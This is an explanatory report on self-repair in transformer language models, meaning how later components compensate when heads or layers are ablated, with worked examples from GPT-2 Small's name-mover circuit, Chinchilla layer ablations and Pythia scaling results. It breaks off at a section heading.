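# Self-repair in language models after internal components are removed

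## What does it mean to remove part of a language model, and what counts as repair?

Self-repair is the tendency of a trained language model to partly compensate for the loss of one of its internal components. When researchers disable a component while the model runs, later components change their outputs, which offsets some of the damage. This happens within one forward pass, a single run of the network from the input text to a prediction of what comes next. The model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, don't change. A team led by Kevin Wang reported a case in 2022 and called it backup behaviour. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found something similar when they disabled whole layers of a larger model, and named it after the mythical monster that grows new heads.

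Self-repair is a topic in interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. One of the field's basic tools is ablation, which means disabling part of a model and running the model again to see what gets worse. If little gets worse, the natural conclusion is that the part did little.

That conclusion can be badly wrong. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, contains three components that push strongly towards the right name in sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The model's preference for "Mary" over "John" there is typically 2.57 on a scale explained below, which means odds of about 13 to 1. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that disabling all three components changes that figure by only 0.28. A preference 0.28 weaker would still mean odds of about 10 to 1.

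### The parts of the network

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Nearly all work on self-repair uses the description of this process from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

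Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from one token's position to another's. When GPT-2 Small continues the sentence about the drink, a head can move information about "Mary" from near the start to the last position. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of many small units called neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 Small. From here on, "component" means a head, an attention layer, an MLP layer or a neuron.

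No layer overwrites what came before. Each one takes the current vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. The running sum at a given token position is the residual stream:

r = e + C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

Here e is the token's starting vector and each C is the output of one component. A component's output stays in the stream unless a later component adds the opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

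To make a prediction, a language model first normalises the final residual stream (using LayerNorm or a simpler variant, RMSNorm), dividing it by a number proportional to its overall size. It then multiplies the result by its output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Researchers therefore usually centre the logits, subtracting their average, before comparing one run with another. They also often report a logit margin, such as the 2.57 above, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a competitor.

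### What to put in the gap

The residual stream is a sum, so a simple way to remove a component is to leave its term out. This is called zero ablation because it sets the component's output to a vector of zeros. However, it can give later layers an input unlike those they received in training. A head may add much the same vector on every text, in which case the later layers were trained with that vector always present. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that an activation of zero has no special meaning. The method is still common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, acknowledges that the value is arbitrary, and repeats the experiments with another method as a check.

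Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over many texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the output that the same component produced on a different text. Both are more selective than zeroing the output. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes them as deleting the information that varies across the chosen texts and keeping whatever is constant across them.

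When an experimenter replaces an activation with one from another text, the choice of texts determines what information is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Inserting an activation from "The Louvre is in" removes the identity of the landmark, but the network still has the information that this is an English sentence about a location. If the activation comes from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum instead, the language changes and the landmark stays the same.

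Mean ablation runs the network once with a component's average output, which may be a vector the component never produces. Resample ablation runs the network many times with real outputs and averages the effects. McGrath and colleagues preferred resample ablation and drew replacements from 15 other prompts. On average, this brought the ablated layer's direct effect on the answer to about zero, though the effect varied a lot between replacements.

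Even resampling can put the network in a state that no input would produce, because the inserted vector, though natural by itself, comes from a different text than the rest of the stream. Rushing and Nanda (2024) note in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that ablation in general can create such impossible states. Training never shaped the network's behaviour in these states, so some of what happens after an ablation may be an artifact of the intervention.

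*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) splits the harm from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried about the text. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the network process the text as if it were different text or leave it with contradictory signals. If an attention head normally carries the name "Mary" and the replacement comes from a sentence about Alice, the network loses the information that the name is Mary, which is deletion, and receives false information that it is Alice, which is spoofing.

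To isolate the effect of deleting a component's information, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, for the median component, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation, and 18% as much as resample ablation. It contains no more information about the particular text than zero does, so the extra damage from the usual methods must come from spoofing, where the replacement value misleads later components. Most of the damage those methods measure on this task therefore has little to do with the missing information.

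Studies of self-repair are harder to compare because they replaced the removed component's output with different values. Wang's team used averages, McGrath and colleagues used outputs from other prompts of the same task, and Rushing and Nanda used outputs from unrelated training text. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat every replacement value as a dose of disturbance on one common scale. They argue that the standard methods deliver a different dose on each prompt, and that the data determine the dose when the experimenter should.

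### Direct effect and total effect

There are two obvious ways to ask how much a component contributes to an answer, and self-repair shows up as a disagreement between them.

One way needs no ablation at all. The residual stream is a sum, and multiplying by the output matrix respects sums. Normalisation does not quite, because its scale depends on the whole stream, but researchers get around this by holding the scale at the value it took in the intact run. The answer's logit then splits into one term per component:

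logit = w·e/s + w·C₁/s + w·C₂/s + … + w·Cₙ/s + b

In this expression, w is the answer's row of the output matrix, with some fixed weights from the normalisation step absorbed into it, s is the fixed scale, and b is a constant. The term w·C/s is the component's direct effect, which is the amount its output adds to the answer's logit when everything else is held fixed. Only components at the last token position can have a direct effect. Anything computed at an earlier position can reach the prediction only through an attention head, so its contribution counts as part of that head's direct effect.

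Measuring the total effect does require an ablation. The experimenter records the answer's logit in a normal run, then runs the model again with the component's output replaced and lets every later component recompute from the altered stream. The total effect is the change in the logit. McGrath and colleagues use the language of causal inference to describe both effects in terms of the same intervention, replacing one component's output. The other components are free to change when measuring the total effect, but for the direct effect the experimenter freezes them at their outputs from the normal run.

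One would expect the total effect of ablating a component to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components that use its output. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, and a later head uses its output to contribute another 0.3. Ablating the first head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.8. If no later component uses the output, the logit falls by exactly 0.5.

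McGrath and colleagues began with this expectation, but in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, they found that the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and most layers. The expectation assumes that later components either build on an earlier output or ignore it. If some of them counteract that output, or contribute more when it is absent, the loss can be smaller than 0.5.

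### The measure

Rushing and Nanda turn the disagreement into a number:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

The first term is what actually happened to the logit, and the second is what would have happened if nothing downstream had changed. The remainder must come from later changes in the network.

Their worked example uses a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct token's logit. They replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated text, which is unlikely to favour this token, so the direct effect drops to about zero, a change of −0.5. But the final logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the later parts of the network made up 0.3 of the 0.5 lost.

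The sign is easy to misread. The second row of the table below is Rushing and Nanda's example, and the other rows apply the same formula to invented numbers. Each row assumes that the ablation brings the direct effect to zero.

| Direct effect before ablation | Change in the logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Nothing downstream made up the loss |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
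| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | Downstream breakage |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair of a push against the answer |

Overcorrection occurs when the later changes exceed the loss, so the model favours the right token more strongly without the head than with it. Rushing and Nanda saw this on individual tokens in real text.

The last two rows both have a self-repair of −0.3, but a negative value means opposite things depending on whether the head pushed towards or against the answer. In the fifth row, the head pushed towards the answer, and removing it made later components do worse as well, as one would expect. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair. In the sixth, the head pushed against the answer. Removing it should have raised the logit by 0.5, but later components offset part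 of the ablation by lowering the logit, which held the rise to 0.2.

Self-repair is the sum of the changes in direct effect across all later components, plus any contribution from the final normalisation rescaling the altered stream. Because this is a net figure, a value of 0.3 could come from one later head that adds 0.3, or from several that together add 0.9 while others lose 0.6. A value of zero could mean that nothing downstream changed, or that repair and breakage cancelled out. When a poor replacement disrupts later components and lowers the logit, which Li and Janson call spoofing, it hides some of the repair.

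McGrath and colleagues measure compensation slightly differently from Rushing and Nanda. They add up the changes in direct effect over the later attention and MLP layers, with no separate term for normalisation. Rushing and Nanda start from the final logit, so their measure includes all compensation, including any from normalisation. The two measures are closely related, but percentages from the two studies are not directly comparable.

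The formula also accounts only for a component's direct effect on the answer's logit, and many components have almost none. For example, a head that only supplies information to other heads has a direct effect near zero, so the formula reduces to the change in the logit when the head is ablated. If ablation lowers the logit a lot, the formula gives a large negative number. If the network compensates for the missing information, the formula gives roughly zero, the same as for a head that does nothing. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge the restriction to direct effects as a strong limitation of their work, and it also applies to most published measurements of self-repair.

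### What self-repair is not

In software engineering, "self-repair" usually refers to a model fixing a program it wrote. The program fails its tests, and the model receives the error message and tries again. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested seven models this way on 164 short programming problems, with up to five attempts at each, and the share solved rose by between 4.9 and 17.1 percentage points. The fault there is in the program, and the model corrects it in a new run with the error message in its prompt. In this report, self-repair refers to a response to damage inside the model, which is complete before the model produces its next token.

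Recovery through further training resembles self-repair, but it changes the model's weights, whereas self-repair uses the weights the model already has. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to pick out names of people, places and organisations. They then deleted the half of its neurons most strongly associated with place names. Its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and completeness on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. Without that extra training, the score would have stayed at 0.034.

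Plain redundancy is the hardest of the three to distinguish from repair, because the two can look identical from the outside. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) showed that a large share of attention heads can be removed after training with no significant loss, and that some layers need only one head. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury (2026) zeroed 729 heads in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, without retraining. The model's predictions on a standard collection of Wikipedia text got slightly better, although Chowdhury had used the same benchmark to identify the redundant heads.

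A model can still give the right answer after losing a component, even without self-repair. Some heads contribute almost nothing on the text in question, so removing them leaves almost nothing to make up for. Others do contribute, but the model can get the answer right without them. For example, two heads might each add 0.5 to the right answer's logit in a model that prefers this answer by a margin of 3. If one head is removed and the other still adds exactly 0.5, the margin drops to 2.5. The model still gives the right answer, but self-repair is zero because nothing has made up for the lost 0.5. Self-repair would require the second head to add more than 0.5 once the first is gone, or some other later component to change what it adds.

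An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence of repair. McGrath and colleagues distinguish repair from redundancy, describing their model as "not just" redundant but "actively self-repairing". They have good evidence that the model is not just redundant, because they compared each later layer's direct effect with and without the ablation and found layers whose contribution had changed. Calling the repair active is a stronger claim, since a later component can change its output simply because its input has changed. Redundancy and self-repair can also occur together, and Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may partly explain why so many heads seemed dispensable to Michel and colleagues.

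## What happens when the heads that copy a name are removed from GPT-2 Small?

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the first known case of self-repair while checking something else. They wanted to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. In this task, called indirect object identification, the model should predict the name of the indirect object, Mary, who receives the drink, rather than John's.

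The team built its test sentences from 15 templates, filled at random with common first names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

### How the model finds the name

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9. Wang and colleagues traced most of the task to 26 of the 144 heads, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

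Heads in the early and middle layers detect that "John" has occurred before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject), carry this information to the last position in the sentence. There it lowers the attention weight that later heads give to "John". Each head gives every token so far a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and copies information from each token in proportion to its weight.

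Three of those later heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend mostly to "Mary" and add a vector to the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a single name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

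Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, even though it is the right answer. They are called negative name mover heads, or negative heads for short. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would help because training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### The knockout

Most types of head in this circuit have several copies, so the team wanted to check for any name movers it had missed. It removed all three known ones at once using mean ablation, which replaced each head's output with its average output on sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar and removes the information about who should get the drink.

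The three heads are the main source of the right name, so one would expect the margin to collapse. It fell by 5%.

Wang and colleagues then measured every head's direct effect again, with the name movers removed. Several heads that had contributed only slightly were now the main contributors. The negative heads pushed less strongly against "Mary", and one of them, 10.7, now pushed in favour of it. The team picked out eight of the heads that favoured the right name after the knockout and called them backup name mover heads: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. Four of them resemble the name movers, attending to "Mary" and copying it. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two attend mainly to "John".

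This list deserves some caution. It includes heads that had an effect above 2% and didn't already belong to another group, a choice the team describes as arbitrary. More importantly, a head can respond only to changes in earlier layers. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as two of the name movers and come before the third, so removing the name movers doesn't change their inputs. Ahmad and colleagues leave both heads out of their tests on this circuit because removing 9.6 and 9.9 can't change their inputs. At most, the final normalisation can rescale what they contribute. This is also true of the S-inhibition heads, some of which favoured the right name after the knockout. Ranking heads by their direct effect after a knockout therefore picks up heads that were contributing all along as well as those whose contribution grew.

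Two later papers repeated the removals and reproduced the basic result, the backup behaviour. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) used 128 pairs of names in eight versions of the prompt, and *ObserverBench* (2026) repeated the removals as a preliminary to other experiments.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout caused the compensation. GPT-2's developers trained it with this technique, which sets random activations to zero during training and so favors a model that works with parts missing. Wang and colleagues did not test this idea, and they described both the reason for the compensation and its mechanism as "still unclear".

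### Where the compensation comes from

Gong and colleagues later set the outputs of the three name movers to zero and added up each group's direct effect on the margin between the two names, before and after. They used a single template, with four random samples of 96 sentences each.

| Source | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
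| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The "everything else" row is the total minus the heads' contributions, and it covers the MLP layers and the starting vector. Small mismatches come from rounding.

The name movers contributed 2.52 to the margin, nearly all of it, but removing them lowered the margin by only 0.28. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, applied here to the margin, later changes made up 2.24, or 89%, of the lost contribution.

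The backup heads supplied about half of the repair. The other half came from the remaining 133 heads, whose combined effect changed from lowering the right name's advantage to raising it. Gong and colleagues don't break this group down, but it includes the two negative heads, which Wang and colleagues had found to push less strongly against the right name after the knockout. So a good part of the repair probably came from this weaker push against the right name.

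Removing more heads supports this. Removing only the eight backups lowers the margin by 0.30, so each group looks dispensable as long as the other is present. Removing both groups lowers it by 1.30, more than twice the sum of the two separate losses. The eleven heads had been contributing 3.09 directly, so other components compensated for about 1.79 even with all the backups gone.

Removing more heads can do less damage. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with outputs from sentences about other people, and the margin fell by 3.68. It fell further when they replaced only the 26 heads in the circuit. The combined effect of heads on this task is not the sum of their individual effects, which is also why a search that tests heads one at a time tends to miss the backups.

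### Holding the backups still

The removals show that the backup heads matter once the name movers are gone, but not that the change in the backups matters, because removing a head takes away its original contribution along with any increase. To isolate the effect of the change, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backup heads, which kept their original contribution but could not respond to the removal.

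This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.72. The backups' response therefore helps keep the answer right.

Gong and colleagues warn against dividing 0.57 by the total repair and treating the result as the backups' share. The backups' direct contribution had risen by 1.11, yet blocking their response lowered the margin by only about half as much, probably because freezing is itself a disturbance that other components compensate for. Freezing other heads can lower the margin far more. When the team froze the eight heads whose direct effects had grown the most, a selection that repeatedly included the negative head 10.7, the margin fell by 1.62.

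The response is also gradual. Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter, and the margin slid from 2.58 to 2.50, 2.44, 2.40 and finally 2.36. Over the same steps, the size of the backups' outputs grew by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15%, with no threshold at which they suddenly came on. (Ahmad and colleagues use the same circuit to test whether such responses are simply proportional to the disturbance.)

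Head 10.6 helps explain this. In the intact model, it already attends to the correct name, "Mary", with a weight of 0.29, but it adds only 0.07 to the margin. After the removal, it adds 0.21.

### Copy suppression

The negative heads have a clearer explanation. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on a large sample of ordinary web text and found that it mostly suppresses the copying of earlier words. For example, "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", not a repeat of "love".

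1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text. Here they predict "love", which would give "All's fair in love and love".
2. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction by attending back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

This is called copy suppression, and it is useful because the model would otherwise often wrongly predict a word that has just occurred. To measure how much of head 10.7's behaviour it explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except these steps. The reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

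In the sentence about the drink, the copied word happens to be the right answer. The name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, and the negative heads then attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, though not by enough to change the model's top prediction. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is much weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the name movers add 2.5 to the margin and the negative heads respond by subtracting 1. Removing the name movers also removes that subtraction, so the margin falls by only 1.5. The formula counts the difference between 2.5 and 1.5 as self-repair, even though no other head has started to do what the name movers did.

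McDougall and colleagues checked that the name movers control this suppression. They replaced only the input that the negative heads received from the name movers, using activations from sentences about other people. Normally the negative heads attend more to "Mary" than to "John". After the change, the gap in attention was just 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

One copy-suppression head can also compensate for the loss of another. Head 11.10 comes one layer after 10.7, so it reads a residual stream in which 10.7 has already weakened the copied name. When researchers remove 10.7, the name stays strong and 11.10 suppresses it more, which makes up for the lost suppression of the answer.

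### Where the 39% comes from

McDougall and colleagues also estimated how much of the self-repair on this task comes from copy suppression. They ablated the name movers and recorded the contribution of each later head to the margin, before (x) and after (y). The share of the repair due to a head c is then:

share of c = (y_c − x_c) / Σ(y_i − x_i)

The denominator sums over all the components downstream of the name movers. The team found that the two negative heads together account for 39% of the total gain. For example, if the downstream components gained 2.0 in total, the negative heads would have gained 0.78. The team attributes nearly all of the negative heads' share to copy suppression, because the name movers control where the negative heads attend.

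The 39% is copy suppression's share of the compensation, not the fraction of the name movers' contribution that it restored. The compensation is a net total, so any later heads that do worse after the ablation shrink it and raise every other head's share.

It is also unclear which heads the team removed. According to the text, they removed all three name movers, but the caption of the plot behind the calculation mentions only those in layer 9. If they removed only the layer 9 heads, then 10.0, which is also a name mover, would count among the heads doing the repairing, and any increase in its contribution would reduce the negative heads' share. Still, 39% fits reasonably well with Gong and colleagues' separate measurements, in which about half of the compensation came from heads that are not on the list of backups.

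### Why the backup heads are different

Backup heads and negative heads both raise the margin after the name movers go, but they do so by opposite changes in attention.

| | While the name movers write "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After the name movers are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend more to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Attend less, so they suppress less |
| Backup heads | Attend less to "Mary" | Raises its logit | Attend more, so they copy more |

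Some of the evidence that name movers affect where later heads attend comes from the model's weights. For 141 names, McDougall and colleagues multiplied the matrices that determine what a name mover writes by the matrices that determine where a later head attends. The products indicate that writing a name draws the negative heads' attention toward that name and pushes the backup heads' attention away from it.

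So the name movers suppress the backup heads. The name movers express their prediction through the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". To test whether this direction also suppresses the backups, McDougall and colleagues removed it from the input to the later heads, which made little difference to most backup heads. Those heads must be responding to some other part of the name movers' output, which the team could not identify.

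The same experiments complicate the account of copy suppression. Adding more of the "Mary" direction to the negative heads' input makes them attend more to "Mary", as the three steps suggest. But when the team broke head 10.7's attention into parts, the rest of the name movers' output mattered slightly more than this direction. The evidence for what the negative heads do is therefore stronger than the evidence for what triggers them.

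### One small model and one kind of sentence

This unusually well-studied case is enough to prove that self-repair exists. It also shows that two quite different processes can produce compensation in the same forward pass, though one case can't establish how common either process is.

The task is narrow, and the results depend on its details. Wang and colleagues added a short sentence that mentioned "Mary" once more, such as "Mary had a good day", so that discarding the repeated name no longer reliably gave the answer. The average margin fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model favoured the wrong name 23% of the time. Scores on the ordinary task also vary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for GPT-2 Small on its version, far below 99.3%. Repair measured on 15 templates may not look the same in ordinary prose.

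Other models may not do the task with the same kinds of heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) studied three models with about a billion active parameters each, several times the size of GPT-2 Small. In Pythia 1B, removing the heads that look like name movers raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 53 points and reversed the model's preference, from a margin of +4.00 to −0.47. In OLMo 1B, the S-inhibition heads were the most important. OLMoE resembled GPT-2 Small more in one respect, because removing its five strongest name movers lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with 0.6 for random heads in the same layers.

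Some other models behave in partly similar ways. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, in a weaker form, in Pythia models trained without dropout. In a version of GPT-2 Small that Stanford researchers trained separately, one head suppressed the right name less after the name movers were removed, much as 10.7 does. But it attended equally to both names, unlike the copy suppression heads in the original model.

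The backup heads are the least certain part of this case. Gong and colleagues note that GPT-2 Small on this task is the only setting with a documented list of backup heads, so methods for finding backups can be checked against known examples only there. The list has eight heads, two of which can't respond to the removal of the name movers. It is probably also incomplete. When Gong and colleagues made their own list from the intact model, it included two heads that Wang and colleagues had not named, 11.1 and 11.6, and further tests supported both.

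## How large and how reliable is the compensation?

When its name movers are removed, GPT-2 Small compensates for about 89% of their contribution, but that figure comes from one small model completing one kind of sentence. McGrath and colleagues measured compensation at every layer of a model more than 50 times larger, on a different task.

### Removing whole layers

"The Hydra Effect" used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which has 32 attention layers, each followed by an MLP layer. The model showed self-repair even though its developers trained it without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. Wang's team had guessed that dropout caused self-repair in GPT-2 Small.

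The 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements built to test methods of editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation and stops before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". The model could complete all of the prompts correctly. For each prompt, the team ablated every attention and MLP layer in turn, with 15 resampled replacements. They measured compensation as the total change in the later layers' direct effects on the token that the intact model ranks first.

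In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. The other later attention layers contributed almost exactly as much as before. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the answer's logit, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

Most later attention layers may have made no use of layer 18's output, or they may have used it and layer 20's larger output may have substituted for it. McGrath and colleagues point out that distinguishing these possibilities would require ablating several layers at once, which they did not do. They also describe the evidence from individual examples as "largely anecdotal", so they went on to measure every layer on every prompt.

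### What the slope and the 92% mean

To summarise the results for an ablated layer, the team fitted a straight line through its 1,209 prompts:

compensation ≈ a + b × direct effect

The direct effect here is measured in the intact run. The slope b is the extra compensation per additional unit of direct effect lost. If the line passes through the origin, b is the share of the loss that later layers make up.

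Suppose a is zero and the slope b is 0.7. On a prompt where the removed layer contributed 1.0 to the logit, later layers make up 0.7, and the logit falls by 0.3. On a prompt where it contributed 2.0, they make up 1.4, and the logit falls by 0.6. If the slope were 1, later layers would make up the entire loss.

The slope was below one for every attention layer after layer 13, so ablating these layers still lowers the logit, but by much less than their direct effects. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where later changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

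The line fitted best at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance in compensation, so the layer's original contribution predicts the compensation quite accurately. The 92% doesn't measure how large the compensation is, as the 70% does. If later layers made up a tenth of the loss on nearly every prompt, the slope would be only 0.1, but the line could still explain 92% of the variance.

The name "Hydra effect" suggests that another attention layer replaces the missing one, which doesn't describe layer 23 very well. When the team ablated earlier layers, later attention layers accounted for much more of the response. By layer 22, the MLP layers predicted the response better than the attention layers did. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where almost all of it came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less strongly, and there was little sign of another attention layer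 taking over.

This method has less to measure at both ends of the network. Ablating an early layer does a lot of damage, but early layers have almost no direct effect on the answer, so later layers have little direct effect to replace. The last layers do have direct effects, but few layers after them could compensate.

### Single heads in ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time, on ordinary text, because factual prompts are a narrow sample of what language models read and a whole attention layer is a large component to remove. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B and a million tokens from The Pile, the text collection that model was trained on. They ran similar tests on other models, including GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M and Llama-7B, sometimes with less text.

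A head typically has a substantial direct effect on only a small fraction of tokens. Averaging over all tokens would mostly measure the effect of replacing a head where it has little direct effect. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, or 20,000 out of a million.

On these tokens, many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied a lot between heads, even within one layer. Rushing and Nanda reject rules such as "all late heads are repaired by 70%".

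Rushing and Nanda informally observed that models don't seem to compensate for losing two common types of heads: those that attend to the previous token, and induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. They suggest that these jobs may be so basic that the model always relies on particular heads to do them.

The variation between tokens is larger still. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads, 20.6 and 22.11, were clearly repaired on average, but some tokens showed almost no repair and others showed overcorrection. For the other two heads, the direct effect on a token had no clear relationship to the change in the logit after ablation. One of them, 20.14, had large direct effects on some tokens, which suggests that later parts of the network were making up for nearly all of its contribution.

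McGrath and colleagues had seen a similarly weak relationship when ablating many whole layers. Rushing and Nanda suspected that removing a whole layer was too drastic and that smaller ablations would give cleaner results, but the smaller ablations did not. The close fit at layer 23 may be partly due to the prompts, which all call for a fact about a named subject, whereas a million tokens of The Pile include many kinds of prediction.

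### Why one percentage is misleading

Rushing and Nanda don't give an overall figure for the share of a head's contribution that gets repaired. A head's direct effect on a token is often close to zero, so an average of the per-token ratios of self-repair to direct effect would include some huge values.

A single token on which a head has a tiny direct effect can distort the head's average self-repair percentage. If the head contributes 0.01 to a token's logit, and the logit happens to rise by 0.2 when the head is ablated, self-repair is 0.21, or 2,100% of the direct effect. If self-repair is 50% on each of 99 other tokens, the average over all 100 is 70.5%.

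Keeping only the tokens with the largest direct effects reduces the problem. Rushing and Nanda also set values below 0% to 0% and values above 100% to 100% when estimating how much one mechanism contributes. This makes the average stable but harder to interpret. An average of 30% could mean that the mechanism makes up for 30% of the loss on every token, or that it makes up for all of the loss on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. They acknowledge that their estimate may be closer to the second case.

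The fitted line in the Chinchilla study avoids this problem because fitting it doesn't involve dividing by the direct effect on a single prompt. But the slope is still an average across prompts, so the 70% figure does not predict the amount of repair on any one prompt.

### Larger models can repair less

Neither study tested whether repair changes with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested this on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on the same text in the same order, so size is the main difference between them.

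The task was again to complete a sentence with the right name. All six models ranked the right name higher at least 99% of the time, with average margins between 3.95 and 5.05. In each model, the team identified the heads that attend to this name and raise its logit, as the name movers do in GPT-2 Small.

To compare the models fairly, the team zeroed heads in each one in order of importance until the lost direct contribution to the margin was about 0.8, scaling down the last head where necessary. Removing the same number of heads from each model would have removed unequal contributions, because ten heads contribute 1.3 to the margin in one model and 3.7 in another. The team then tested the models on 2,000 new sentences.

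| Pythia model | Direct contribution lost | Change in the margin | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models made up for more than the loss, while the three largest made up for less than half of it. The drop is abrupt, mostly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Gupta and colleagues had only one trained model of each size, so the drop might occur at a different size in another training run.

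Some components of the larger models respond to the removal even though repair is weak overall. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the net change across the other attention heads offset only 0.07 of the loss, but when the team froze the 34 heads that responded most helpfully, the margin fell by a further 0.30. This may be because many heads change in opposite directions and largely cancel out, but the team has not yet tested this. In the 1-billion-parameter model, a single head accounted for at least 90% of the helpful attention response.

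Compensation also declines with model size when the damage is more realistic. Companies often make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights at lower precision, which is called quantisation. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of the name-finding heads to 4 bits, which weakened them without switching them off. The rest of the network compensated for 45% of the lost contribution in the smallest Pythia model and 9% in the largest. In OPT, a family of models from Meta, the share fell from 59% at 125 million parameters to 2% at 6.7 billion.

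Compensation was even less reliable when many attention heads were removed at once. The team removed half of the eligible heads at random, and these can include heads that would have compensated for the others. Average repair was close to zero, with no clear trend across model sizes.

The Pythia results show that a high figure from a small model, such as the 89% in GPT-2 Small, is a poor guide to larger models, but they don't establish a general law that large models repair less. The Chinchilla model is about the same size as the second-largest Pythia model, yet it restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers, compared with 32% for the Pythia model. The two experiments used different tasks, removed different components and put different values in their place, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

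### Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

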